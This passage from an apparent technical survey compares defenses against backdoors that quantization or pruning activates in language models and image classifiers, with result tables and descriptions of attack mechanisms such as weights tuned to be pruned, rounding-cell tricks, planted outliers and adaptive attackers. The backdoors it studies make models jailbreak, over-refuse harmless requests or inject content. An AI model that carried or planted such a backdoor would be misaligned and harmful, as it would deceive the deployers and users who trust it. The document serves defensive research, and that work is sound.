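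Full-span repair needs a smaller adapter when it uses fewer prompts, because fewer directions appear. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reducing the number of prompts from 50 to 10 shrank the adapter from 2,653 to 570 MiB, while average attack success rose only from 0.37% to 0.81%. Increasing the rank is less useful. In the content-injection test on this model, attack success was 0.44% at both rank 32 and rank 256, but the rank-256 adapter was 0.78 GiB larger. The adapter can also be compressed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation on Quantization Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that ordinary low-rank corrections can be stored at 8 bits instead of 16, although the effect on backdoor suppression would need to be tested separately.

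The adapter adds computation too. For a module with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, rank 32 adds about 3% to the number of multiplications. A rank of 636, the average for full-span repair on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, adds about 62%.

### Tampering that barely shows on ordinary prompts

ReQOR can restore only directions that appear in the differences recorded on the calibration prompts. Suppose ordinary prompts gave the module in the example only the input (1, 0), and a trigger phrase gave it (0, 1). The recorded differences would all point along (0.8, 0.6). The trigger's error, (−0.006, 0.008), is perpendicular to that direction, so even full-span repair would leave it unchanged.

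Seo and colleagues name this as an open weakness and did not test it. Keeping the differences small would be hardest for content injection and over-refusal, because these attacks make the quantized model misbehave on ordinary prompts, so some of its internal outputs must differ there. A backdoor triggered by a rare phrase doesn't need to change the model's behavior on ordinary prompts.

In the closest published test, Li and colleagues trained a backdoored image classifier to keep its full-precision and quantized activations alike, and their defense still reduced attack success from 99.61% to 1.65%. They credit the batch normalization statistics, which ReQOR doesn't have. A defender can partly compensate by adding prompts that resemble the riskiest real inputs, such as tool outputs or harmful requests. These prompts need no labels, since the original model supplies the correct computation,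 but they will expose an unknown trigger phrase only by luck.

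## Defending models that are pruned

Pruning needs its own defenses because it deletes weights rather than rounding them, so the defender has no rounding direction to reverse. The attack depends on predicting which weights the user will delete. A defender can try to make that prediction wrong or undo the damage after pruning.

Researchers also use pruning to remove ordinary backdoors. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes deleting neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, and *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) reports experiments that delete a language model's attention heads. The attacks below are a different problem because pruning activates the backdoor.

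### How a score selects the weights to delete

Suppose a unit has weights of 0.40, 0.30, −0.20 and −0.10, and misbehaves when its output exceeds 0.6. If all four inputs are 1, the output is 0.40, which is benign. The attacker wants pruning to delete the two negative weights, since the other two add up to 0.70. The user prunes at 50% sparsity, which removes half the weights.

| Method | Scores | Weights kept | Output |
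|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | none | All four | 0.40 |
| Magnitude | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40 and 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Wanda, calibration inputs of size 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0.40, 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 and 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Wanda, calibration inputs of size 1, 1, 3, 1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.40 and −0.20 | 0.20 |

With the last set of calibration data, pruning keeps one of the negative weights, and the backdoor stays inactive. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to keep the layer's output on the calibration data close to the original, so including inputs like the four 1s in that data would move the output from 0.70 back toward 0.40.

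Egashira and colleagues found in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* that an attacker could calculate Wanda scores once, on the untampered model, and use them against all three pruning methods in vLLM. They hid the misbehavior by adjusting only the 1% or 5% of weights with the lowest scores. Pruning deleted more than 99% of those weights in most settings, even though the user's calibration data differed from the attacker's.

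### The test bed for language models

Egashira and colleagues tested five chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo, Gemma and Mistral families. They tampered with each to produce jailbreaks, over-refusal or content injection, then pruned it in seven ways. Two of these used the 2:4 pattern, which deletes two of every four neighboring weights so that supported graphics cards can run the model faster. The researchers left out magnitude pruning at 50% because it severely damages even untampered models. It cut Qwen2.5-7B's average score on five benchmarks from 71.2% to 24.6%.

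The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates among the five models, in percent.

| Pruning | Jailbreak | Over-refusal | Content injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–9 | 1–2 | 0–1 |
| Magnitude, 20% | 89–96 | 93–97 | 62–94 |
| Wanda, 20% | 87–96 | 91–95 | 27–76 |
| Wanda, 50% | 81–93 | 96–98 | 97–100 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 64–80 | 63–99 | 63–96 |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 22–93 | 25–79 | 2–25 |
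| SparseGPT, 50% | 36–89 | 45–99 | 9–62 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 19–71 | 19–58 | 5–35 |

The attack's success rate exceeded 90% with all three pruning methods, but with SparseGPT it depended heavily on the model and the behavior. The attack also worked on larger models. After Wanda pruned 50% of its weights, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 misbehaved in 91% to 99.5% of cases, depending on the behavior.

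There is much less evidence on defenses for pruned language models than for quantized ones, for which Seo and colleagues alone compared six methods on four models. The main tests come from the paper that introduced the pruning attack. They cover only jailbreaks, use at most three of the paper's models, and don't include an attacker who prepared for the defense. Nobody appears to have published a defense designed specifically for pruned language models.

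### Testing the pruned model

Comparing a model with its original also works for pruning, but the clean baseline matters more because pruning degrades a model more than quantization does. Wanda at 50% sparsity lowered the clean Qwen2.5-7B's benchmark average from 71.2% to 57.0%, and the 2:4 version lowered it to 37.6%. Pruning also weakens refusals. The same model complied with 7.7% of harmful requests before pruning and 29.0% after 2:4 pruning with Wanda.

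Testing only the pruned model can be misleading. After 2:4 pruning with SparseGPT, a clean Mistral-7B complied with 62.3% of harmful requests and a tampered one with 55.7%, so the tampered model looked slightly safer. Before pruning, the rates were 43.7% and 6.7%, which means that pruning raised compliance by about 19 percentage points in the clean model and 49 in the tampered one. Content injection is easier to spot because clean pruned models mentioned the brand name that the attack plants in at most 0.1% of their answers.

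For image classifiers, a tester can also run standard backdoor detectors. A pruned network still uses ordinary floating-point numbers, so detectors that need gradients work on it unmodified. Tian and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse and MNTD, which learns to recognize backdoored models by training on thousands of clean and backdoored ones. They reported the AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen tampered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

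On three CIFAR-10 classifiers with a backdoor aimed at 30% sparsity, MNTD's AUC rose from 0.52–0.62 before pruning to 0.89–1.00 after, and Neural Cleanse's rose from 0.42–0.54 to 0.78–1.00. When the attacker prepared for a range of sparsities, Neural Cleanse still did well on two of the classifiers but had an AUC of only 0.18 on the third, a VGG-16. MNTD's success on VGG-16 may be partly spurious, because it also tended to rate clean VGG-16 models as suspicious if their training had simulated pruning (AUC 0.79). Each AUC was computed from only five tampered and ten clean models.

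Running detectors before pruning does little good. In *Silent Until Sparse*, Guo, Brau and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in ten image classifiers that 2:4 pruning would activate. Neural Cleanse and ABS did not flag the true target class in any of the nine unpruned classifiers they could test. Guo and colleagues also applied a defense that deletes suspicious channels from the unpruned model, but 2:4 pruning still activated the backdoor, with at least 96.9% success. They recommend checking models after pruning and after any fine-tuning.

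### Changing the method, sparsity or calibration data

Switching the pruning algorithm from Wanda to SparseGPT sometimes lowers the jailbreak rate substantially, but a user can't rely on it. At 50% sparsity, the switch cut the jailbreak rate of the tampered Llama-3.1-8B from 92.3% to 36.0% and raised the benchmark average by 5 points. But on OLMo-2-7B, the jailbreak rate rose from 80.7% to 89.3%.

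Experiments on classifiers show how an attacker can prepare for a change in the pruning method. Some 2:4 software first rearranges the columns of a weight matrix so that more of the large weights survive pruning. This reduced the average success rate of Tian and colleagues' attack from 99.4% to 67.9%, and accuracy from 92.4% to 91.1%. Guo and colleagues then built an attack that keeps every weight meant for deletion no larger than the median weight in its row. Rearranging the columns of such a model doesn't change which weights are pruned, and the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time with or without it.

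Lower sparsity is a weak defense because the attacker of the language models put the entire disguise in the lowest-scoring 1% or 5% of the weights, so deleting 20% removes almost all of it. Pruning 20% preserves utility much better than pruning 50%, but it saves less, and scattered zeros alone don't make a model run much faster on a graphics card.

Tian and colleagues found in 2021 that a backdoor aimed at 30% sparsity often weakened quickly at other settings. When they trained a backdoor for the whole range from 30% to 50%, it succeeded at least 89% of the time within that range, except on one classifier at 30% sparsity, where it succeeded 65% of the time. It also still worked when they slightly changed how their pruning tool scored filters, the groups of weights that the tool deletes together.

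In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, changing the calibration data had almost no effect with Wanda. With SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, replacing encyclopedia text with Open Platypus, a collection of reasoning tasks, lowered the jailbreak rate from 86.7% to 55.0% and over-refusal from 67.8% to 28.3%. Calibrating on math problems, another reasoning set, had no such benefit. Egashira and colleagues report no utility figures for these swaps.

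They also chose calibration data more deliberately, using about 2,500 harmful requests, each followed by a refusal. They call this security-aware calibration. The table compares it with calibration on encyclopedia text at 50% sparsity. Values are percentages.

| Model and method | Jailbreak rate, ordinary text | Jailbreak rate, refusals | Benchmark average, ordinary text | Benchmark average, refusals |
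|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | 36.0 | 0.1 | 43.7 | 39.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SparseGPT | 89.3 | 1.0 | 47.8 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SparseGPT | 86.7 | 3.7 | 56.0 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda | 92.3 | 93.3 | 38.6 | 37.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, Wanda | 80.7 | 86.7 | 46.6 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda | 93.0 | 90.3 | 55.2 | 54.9 |

The jailbreaks almost disappeared under SparseGPT but not under Wanda. With SparseGPT, benchmark scores fell by an average of 3.6 points. The likely reason for the difference is that SparseGPT has an adjustment step designed to preserve the original model's outputs on the calibration data, while Wanda uses the data only to rank weights. The original model refuses harmful requests, so the adjustment restores some of that behavior, much as the output corrections for quantized models do.

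This result is promising for anyone who already uses SparseGPT, but the test favored the defender. The calibration refusals came from the same dataset that the attacker had used to disguise the model, although the test questions came from a different one. The defender also had to guess that the hidden behavior was a jailbreak. Calibrating only on refusals might make a model refuse harmless requests too, and the five benchmarks would largely fail to detect this. A mixture of ordinary text, harmful requests with refusals, and tasks from the intended use would be a sensible compromise, but no one has published results for such a mixture.

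### Putting back some of the deleted weights

If pruning removes the attacker's disguise, restoring the right weights should bring the disguise back. Egashira and colleagues restored 5% of the weights to models pruned at 50%, leaving 45% deleted. In one version, they restored exactly the weights that the attacker had used for the disguise. In the other, they restored the 5% with the lowest scores in the tampered model. Any user can calculate these scores. The table gives jailbreak rates in percent.

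| Model and method | Nothing restored | Attacker's weights restored | Lowest-scoring 5% restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | 36.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SparseGPT | 89.3 | 2.7 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SparseGPT | 86.7 | 3.7 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda | 92.3 | 1.3 | 35.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B, Wanda | 80.7 | 5.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda | 93.0 | 14.0 | 75.3 |

The version available to any user left a jailbreak rate of at least 34% in five of the six cases. Training the disguise raises the scores of the weights involved, so many are no longer in the bottom 5%, though they still rank low enough for pruning to delete them. The paper gives no benchmark scores for the restored models. Retaining more weights should, if anything, improve utility, but it reduces the memory savings and would break the 2:4 pattern that the hardware requires.

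Egashira and colleagues treat the better version as hypothetical because the user doesn't know the scores from before the attack. That may be too pessimistic when the suspect model was fine-tuned from a public one. The attacker calculated those scores on the untampered starting model, so a defender who has that model could calculate nearly the same scores.

Comparing the two models' weights could narrow the search further. In this attack, training changed only the highest-scoring half of the weights and the lowest-scoring 1% or 5%. A defender could therefore restore only the low-scoring weights that differ from the public model's. This idea is untested, and an attacker could defeat the comparison by changing every weight slightly.

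### Fine-tuning after pruning

vLLM lets users fine-tune a pruned model while keeping the deleted weights at zero. Egashira and colleagues did this with the jailbreak version of Qwen2.5-7B after 2:4 pruning. Fine-tuning on general instructions raised the benchmark average but left the jailbreaks in place. When half the examples were harmful requests with refusals, the jailbreak rate fell to nearly zero within five training steps, and utility improved about as much. At their batch size of 32, five steps is only about 160 examples.

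This was the only defense in the tests that both suppressed the attack and improved the pruned model. But like security-aware calibration, it requires the defender to know which behavior to train against, and the refusals again came from the dataset the attacker had used. The result covers only one model and one behavior. Someone deploying a pruned chat model could reasonably include refusals in any fine-tuning they already plan, since jailbreaks are an obvious risk, but this probably wouldn't remove a planted brand name.

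Backdoors with an unknown input trigger are harder to remove by fine-tuning on clean data. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned image classifiers on clean images equal to 10% of the training data, and the attack still succeeded at least 99.7% of the time. Clean fine-tuning had failed similarly on a quantized classifier.

### Logit-Margin Repulsion for image classifiers

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind QVec, presents a defense that has worked on image classifiers against backdoors triggered by quantization and by pruning. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. A classifier gives each class a raw score, or logit, and picks the class with the highest. A backdoor raises the target class's logit above the others. The defense widens the gap between the highest logit and the others in advance, so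 that the rise caused by the trigger and compression is no longer enough to change the result.

1. Find the likely target class. On a copy of the model, train against the correct labels of clean images until accuracy is close to random guessing. This suppresses normal features more than backdoor features, so the class that keeps the highest average log-probability is the suspect. Yang, Xu and colleagues report that this picked the right class in all their tests.
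2. Train the original on clean images from the other classes, with a penalty whenever the suspect class comes too close to winning. If z_c is the logit of the suspect class c and z_j is the logit of any other class j, the penalty is

$$\max\bigl(0,\; z_c-\max_{j\neq c} z_j+3\bigr).$$

3. Find the inputs to the final layer whose weights for the suspect class changed most during step 2, and disconnect them.
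4. Fine-tune briefly on clean images from every class, since step 2 sacrifices accuracy on the suspect class.
5. Prune or quantize the model.

Suppose the model assigns a picture of a ship a logit of 6.0 for the ship class and 4.5 for the suspect class. The ship class leads by 1.5, so a trigger that raised the suspect class's logit by 2 would change the answer. The penalty is 4.5 − 6.0 + 3 = 1.5, and it reaches zero only when the lead is at least 3. Another, smaller penalty in step 2 keeps the correct class ahead of its closest competitor.

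The defender needs labeled clean images, whereas EFRAP and layer-wise activation correction need no labels. Yang, Xu and colleagues used 1% of the test set, or 100 images for CIFAR-10. They claim success with less than 0.1% of the data, but they varied the amount only for ordinary backdoors, so that figure may not apply to compression-triggered ones.

The defense was tested on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, against attacks from Tian and colleagues. In the distilled attack, the tampered model is also trained to imitate a clean one, which makes it harder to detect. Each entry gives the attack success rate after compression, with clean accuracy in parentheses. Both are percentages.

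| Defense | 50% pruning | 8-bit quantization | 8-bit quantization, distilled attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 (81.7) | 99.7 (91.6) | 99.6 (93.7) |
| Logit-Margin Repulsion | 1.5 (84.1) | 0.5 (91.2) | 0.1 (91.9) |
| Magnitude-based neuron pruning | 4.7 (81.5) | 0.7 (86.3) | 1.0 (87.4) |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | 7.6 (83.3) | 0.5 (90.6) | 80.5 (88.6) |
| Fine-Pruning | 83.0 (83.6) | 84.0 (91.0) | 8.5 (92.3) |
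| EFRAP | 99.4 (90.2) | 0.6 (91.5) | 0.6 (93.8) |
| Layer-wise activation correction | 99.3 (90.2) | 1.1 (91.7) | 1.9 (93.5) |

EFRAP and layer-wise activation correction, both built for quantization, failed completely against the backdoor triggered by pruning. Three other defenses, built for ordinary backdoors, left it with success rates of 7%, 27% and 76%. Logit-Margin Repulsion did best and also raised the pruned model's accuracy by 2.3 points, but that accuracy was still about 7 points below the unpruned original's 90.9%.

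The method is one of several good defenses against backdoors triggered by quantization. On ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, it kept the attack success rate below 0.6% and reduced accuracy by at most 2 points. EFRAP and layer-wise activation correction usually did about as well, so the method's main advantage is that the user can apply it without knowing how someone will later compress the model.

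The pruning result comes from testing one attack on one network, with one dataset and one sparsity level. The method also assumes a single target class, so an attacker could try using several. Like Neural Cleanse, it can't be applied directly to a language model that generates free text.

### Pruning followed by quantization

Users often prune a model and then quantize it to save more memory. Egashira and colleagues tested whether quantization disrupts a backdoor that pruning has activated. They pruned the tampered Qwen2.5-7B models to the 2:4 pattern, then quantized them to FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, or to 4 bits with GPTQ. The table gives attack success in percent.

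| Behavior and pruning method | Pruned only | Pruned, then FP8 | Pruned, then GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, Wanda | 76.7 | 75.7 | 69.3 |
| Over-refusal, Wanda | 96.3 | 96.3 | 95.7 |
| Content injection, Wanda | 81.9 | 81.3 | 77.0 |
| Jailbreak, SparseGPT | 50.7 | 57.3 | 64.7 |
| Over-refusal, SparseGPT | 40.9 | 36.1 | 43.1 |
| Content injection, SparseGPT | 34.7 | 36.3 | 29.6 |

Quantizing the pruned model made little difference, and in one case jailbreaks became 14 points more common. This is unsurprising, because the pruned model already misbehaves and a quantizer is designed to preserve the model's behavior. Unlike a rounding-cell attack, this attack doesn't depend on an exact match that GPTQ could break.

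Most quantization defenses use the model just before quantization as their benign reference. If that model has already been pruned, it may misbehave, and a method such as ReQOR would then restore the misbehavior. The unpruned original is a better reference. ReQOR's formulas would still work with it, since a deleted weight is just a very large error, but the adapter would have much more to correct. Nobody has tested whether a small adapter would be enough.

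## Comparing the defenses on attack suppression and model quality

Several of these treatments can protect the same quantized model, so a deployer needs to know how they compare. Two groups ran head-to-head tests in 2026, and each included its own defense. Yang and colleagues, who developed QVec, published their tests in June, and Seo and colleagues, who developed ReQOR, published theirs later. Because each group had a stake in the results, the design of the tests matters as much as the scores.

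### What makes a comparison fair

Testers should fix every setting before they see an attack result. A real deployer has to, and picking the best setting afterwards makes a defense look better by chance. Suppose five settings all leave a true attack success rate of 10%. On 150 test prompts, each measured rate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{150}} = 0.024,$$

or 2.4 percentage points. If the five measurements are independent, the lowest will average about 7%, although no setting is better than the others.

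Testers should compare the defended model's quality with that of an untampered copy quantized in the same way. Tampering can itself lower benchmark scores, and a comparison with the attacked model hides that loss. Testers should also apply the defense to the untampered copy, since most models that a cautious deployer treats will be untampered.

Defenses should be tested against attacks that work in different ways. Against FlipGuard, the 2024 attack by Egashira and colleagues succeeded at most 5.1% of the time, but ACL, a 2026 attack that also relies on rounding cells, succeeded up to 33.1% of the time. Defenses can fail even more often against attacks that don't use rounding cells. When Yang, Xu and colleagues tested BadNets, an ordinary backdoor that is active at every precision, it succeeded 96.1% of the time against EFRAP and 83.4% of the time against layer-wise activation correction.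 Neither defense was designed to stop such backdoors, but a deployer doesn't know which kind of backdoor a model has.

### Six defenses on four language models

Seo and colleagues used four chat models with roughly 1.5 to 3 billion parameters: two Qwen2.5 models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. They attacked each with the 2024 method, Q-Misalign (2025) and ACL to produce content injection, over-refusal and jailbreaks. They quantized the models with LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4 and averaged attack success over the three formats, which gives 36 combinations of model, attack and behavior.

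The settings for the competing defenses came from earlier studies and were kept fixed. The low-rank error correction was a version of LQER with rank 32, the same as the smaller ReQOR adapter. The table gives the change in MMLU score relative to the undefended attacked model after quantization, as a range over the four models.

| Defense | Highest remaining attack success | Combinations above 5%, out of 36 | MMLU change, in points |
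|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 36 | 0 |
| Noise, σ = 0.001 | 10.9% | 2 | −2.7 to +0.7 |
| Noise, σ = 0.0001 | 47.6% | 11 | +0.5 to +2.7 |
| QVec | 6.2% | 1 | −11.4 to −4.9 |
| QuantGuard | 63.0% | 1 | −0.3 to +1.4 |
| FlipGuard | 33.1% | 12 | −2.9 to −0.4 |
| Low-rank error correction | 60.9% | 20 | +1.1 to +3.0 |
| ReQOR, rank 32 | 11.8% | 5 | +0.5 to +2.3 |
| ReQOR, full-span | 11.3% | 1 | +0.9 to +3.2 |

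QuantGuard, ReQOR and noise at 0.001 all suppressed most of the attacks. Differences of two or three percentage points between them mean little, because a rate of 5% measured on 150 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points.

Low-rank error correction can recover accuracy without removing a backdoor. It raised Llama's MMLU score by 3.0 points, nearly as much as full-span ReQOR, but one jailbreak still worked 43% of the time.

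QuantGuard's 63% comes from the ACL jailbreak on Gemma. This failure is less serious than it looks because few people would deploy the tampered Gemma models, which scored about 25% on MMLU even at full precision. That is no better than random guessing, and a clean Gemma scored 56.6%. The failure still matters because a judge model rated the harmful answers as useful to an attacker. Zheng and colleagues had not tested QuantGuard against jailbreaks. In the other 35 combinations, QuantGuard never left more than 3.8%, a better record than any other defense in the table.

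Averaging over formats also hides some failures. The averages of 10.9% for noise and 11.3% for full-span ReQOR both come from ACL over-refusal on Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the 8-bit version of that model, the attack still succeeded 29.3% of the time with noise and 30.7% with ReQOR, compared with 3.3% with QVec and 1.3% with QuantGuard.

### Low attack success in broken models

QVec reduced model quality mainly at 4 bits. On the two Qwen models, it lowered MMLU by an average of 0.6 and 1.1 points under LLM.int8(), but by about 8 points under the two 4-bit formats. Under NF4, it reduced the ACL jailbreak's success rate on Qwen2.5-3B to 0%, but this has little value because MMLU fell from 63.9% to 24.5%.

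Noise caused a similar failure in one FP4 version of Qwen2.5-3B, where a σ of 0.001 lowered MMLU from 59.9% to 31.7%. The same σ did no such damage to that model in the other 26 set-ups. Without this case, noise would have raised the model's average MMLU by about half a point instead of lowering it by half a point. This single result is a good reason to measure utility on the exact file before deploying it, though not to reject noise as a defense.

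Researchers evaluating a defense should report attack success and utility for the same model and format. If they average the two separately across models, broken models can lower the average attack success rate while the other models keep average utility decent.

### A gain over an attacked model

ReQOR raised MMLU on all four attacked models, but that doesn't mean a repaired model is better than an untampered one. Seo and colleagues also report scores for clean models, which allow a fairer comparison. All scores below are average percentages measured after quantization.

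| Model | Attacked, no defense | Attacked, full-span ReQOR | Clean, no defense | Clean, full-span ReQOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.7 | 63.7 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.2 | 49.1 | 56.0 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.6 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.8 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 59.7 |

If U is the MMLU score after quantization, the gap between a defended model and a clean one splits into two parts:

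$$U_{\text{defended}}-U_{\text{clean}} = (U_{\text{defended}}-U_{\text{attacked}}) + (U_{\text{attacked}}-U_{\text{clean}}).$$

For Gemma, ReQOR gained 0.9 points over a model that was already 7.8 points worse than a clean one, leaving it 6.9 points below the clean model. ReQOR pulls the quantized model toward the suspect original, so it can't restore abilities that the attacker's training destroyed.

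Part of a gain in benchmark score can also come from switching off the backdoor. Gemma with the ACL over-refusal backdoor scored 27.4% on MMLU under NF4, and noise at 0.001 raised that to 49.5%. The active backdoor had probably sharply lowered the original score. The treated model was still 6.5 points below a clean Gemma in the same format.

On clean models, QuantGuard changed MMLU scores by at most 0.3 points. Noise changed them by anywhere from -2.4 to +0.2 points, and FlipGuard lowered them by 0.8 to 3.0 points. QVec lowered them by less than a point on every clean model, far less than on the attacked ones, probably because it overshoots the attacker's hiding step in an attacked model, while its reversals largely cancel in a clean one.

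Full-span ReQOR raised the clean models' average score from 59.3% with ordinary quantization to 60.7%, close to their 61.1% at full precision. But its adapter is so large that the model needs about as much memory as the original at 16 bits. Seo and colleagues don't report clean-model scores for the rank-32 adapter, the version that makes sense when memory is short.

### Why rounding defenses fail against planted outliers

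Q-Misalign, ACL and the 2024 attack all keep the published weights inside rounding cells. Seo and colleagues tested a different mechanism with the attack from *Widening the Gap*, which adds very large weights so that others round to zero. They used it for content injection on Qwen2.5-3B, over-refusal on Llama-3.2-3B and jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-7B. The attack worked in eight of the nine combinations of model and format, and the table reports averages over those eight.

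| Defense | Attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 63.4% |
| Noise, σ = 0.001 | 58.7% | 62.0% |
| QVec | 65.6% | 62.3% |
| QuantGuard | 69.4% | 63.3% |
| ReQOR, rank 32 | 6.9% | 63.6% |
| ReQOR, full-span | 0.3% | 64.0% |

The three defenses that had done well against rounding-cell attacks barely helped. QuantGuard did slightly worse than no defense, but the difference was about 15 answers out of 1,200 and could easily be due to chance.

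The earlier block with an outlier of 7.0 shows why. Its grid values are so far apart that zero is already the best choice for every weight smaller than half a step, so reversing the rounding only increases the error. Some of the new errors might cancel across many weights, but the grid no longer contains values close to those the defender wants to restore.

The weights must also change by a much larger amount before the quantizer stores different values. Noise with a σ of 0.001 is too small to do this, and QuantGuard's training penalizes large changes to the weights.

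ReQOR can compensate for the erased weights because its adapter isn't limited to the grid. The smaller adapter isn't always enough, though. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rank-32 adapter left jailbreak rates of 22.0% under NF4 and 28.7% under FP4, while full-span repair left at most 1.3%.

Seo and colleagues didn't test FlipGuard or low-rank error correction against the outlier attack. Low-rank correction adds values that aren't on the quantization grid, so it could do better against this attack than the rounding defenses. Their test covered only LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, although the attack's main advance was that it worked against more sophisticated quantizers such as AWQ and GPTQ.

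### Four defenses on image classifiers

Yang and colleagues compared noise, EFRAP, layer-wise activation correction and QVec on ResNet-18, VGG13 and MobileNetV2. They used the attack by Hong and colleagues and a rounding-cell attack adapted from language models, and averaged each result over at least three runs. For QVec they required the treated model to keep at least 95% or 98% of its accuracy.

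At 8 bits, QVec with the 95% limit was the most reliable of the four defenses. The highest attack success rate it left was 5.2%, compared with 9.7% for activation correction, 47.5% for EFRAP and 54.7% for noise. It reduced clean accuracy by up to 3.6 points, while activation correction reduced it by at most 1.3 points.

At 4 bits, the order changed. The table covers six 4-bit cases and gives attack success, with clean accuracy in parentheses, both in percent.

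| Classifier, dataset and attack | None | Noise | EFRAP | Activation correction | QVec, 95% limit | QVec, 98% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet, rounding-cell | 96.6 (58.8) | 56.7 (56.9) | 2.3 (56.9) | 1.6 (57.6) | 10.0 (57.0) | no α passed |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet, Hong | 99.0 (58.4) | 99.2 (55.4) | 2.9 (58.8) | 0.3 (58.7) | 1.3 (55.1) | 1.9 (56.8) |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10, rounding-cell | 97.3 (92.9) | 32.8 (69.8) | 5.4 (88.8) | 5.4 (89.0) | 9.3 (87.5) | 18.2 (90.9) |
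| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10, Hong | 97.9 (67.9) | 93.3 (71.1) | 1.5 (85.1) | 1.3 (85.5) | 11.1 (79.6) | 14.3 (82.2) |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny-ImageNet, rounding-cell | 98.2 (32.6) | 25.1 (27.5) | 38.6 (19.5) | 36.7 (20.4) | 12.9 (31.0) | 1.7 (32.4) |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny-ImageNet, Hong | 90.2 (18.6) | 31.3 (3.1) | 2.4 (29.6) | 1.3 (31.5) | 1.5 (36.0) | 1.4 (36.6) |

The noise defense failed in all six cases. On MobileNetV2 with CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy by 23 percentage points, and a third of the rounding-cell attacks still succeeded.

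Activation correction had the lowest attack success in five of the six cases. On ResNet-18 with the rounding-cell attack, EFRAP and activation correction both suppressed the attack better than QVec at about the same accuracy, although Yang and colleagues describe QVec as suppressing attacks much better than other methods at 4 bits on Tiny-ImageNet. QVec was clearly better on MobileNetV2 with the same attack, where EFRAP and activation correction each lost more than 12 points of accuracy. But quantization had already cut that model's accuracy to 32.6% at 4 bits, so it was a poor candidate for deployment.

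In QVec's results for MobileNetV2 on Tiny-ImageNet, the rounding-cell attack oddly succeeded more often under the 95% limit (12.9%) than under the stricter 98% limit (1.7%). Yang and colleagues' algorithm is specified to choose the α with the lowest attack success among those that pass the limit. Any α that passes the 98% limit also passes the 95% limit, so the looser limit could not give a worse result from the same candidates and measurements. Either they chose α in another way or the results vary a lot between runs, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.

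### How much the comparisons can support

The most credible results in each study are those that favor a rival defense. QVec's developers found that activation correction did well, and ReQOR's developers found that QuantGuard did well against rounding-cell attacks. A group with no defense of its own still needs to replicate the results that favor ReQOR and QVec themselves.

Fixed settings suited Seo and colleagues' question, but they don't show how well QVec can perform. A deployer who checked utility would have lowered α in many of the 4-bit cases, which would have preserved some MMLU points and perhaps left more of the backdoor in place. Yang and colleagues were less strict in the classifier study, where they used attack results to choose noise levels and could also use them to choose QVec's α. The study also has no baseline of clean classifiers, so readers can't tell how much of the damage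 came from the attack and how much from the defense.

The largest language model in either comparison has 7 billion parameters and appears only in the outlier test. Neither comparison includes an agent that calls tools, the setting Liu and Yan found missing from earlier research. Seo and colleagues also left out backdoors that need a trigger in the input.

The biggest gap in the evidence is how the defenses perform against adaptive attackers. Seo and colleagues did not test ReQOR against attacks designed to evade it. Yang and colleagues tested QVec against one such attack on an 8-bit Tiny-ImageNet classifier, where QVec cut attack success from 96.3% to 5.5% but also lowered accuracy from 47.8% to 39.7%. The stronger outlier attack later defeated QVec on language models. It is therefore safer to treat the low attack success rates as results against attackers who didn't expect the defense.

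### Choosing a defense

The choice also depends on who might have tampered with the model. Dardini and colleagues distinguish an outsider, who can only target common default quantizers, from an insider at a vendor or integrator, who knows exactly which quantizer will be used. An unusual quantizer is an extra precaution against an outsider but offers little protection against an insider. A model from a supplier who knows the deployment setup therefore needs treatment even if the format is rare.

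None of the treatments is designed for a compromised quantization tool, such as the one in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*. Noise, QVec and QuantGuard all pass the adjusted weights back to the quantizer, which could plant the backdoor again. A deployer should therefore start with a trusted tool and repeat the behavioral and utility tests after any treatment in the table.

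| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Only a quantized file is available | Obtain the original, or use another model | These defenses all need the original |
| Enough memory to run the original at 16 bits | Don't quantize | Ordinary backdoors stay active |
| Language model, about 3% spare memory, 50 ordinary prompts | ReQOR at rank 32 | Left up to 29% attack success against planted outliers |
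| Language model, no spare memory when deployed, 1,000 ordinary prompts and hardware for gradient training | QuantGuard | Doesn't stop planted outliers |
| Language model, no calibration data or training hardware | Noise with a σ of 0.001, at 8 bits if possible | Doesn't stop planted outliers, and can occasionally ruin a model |
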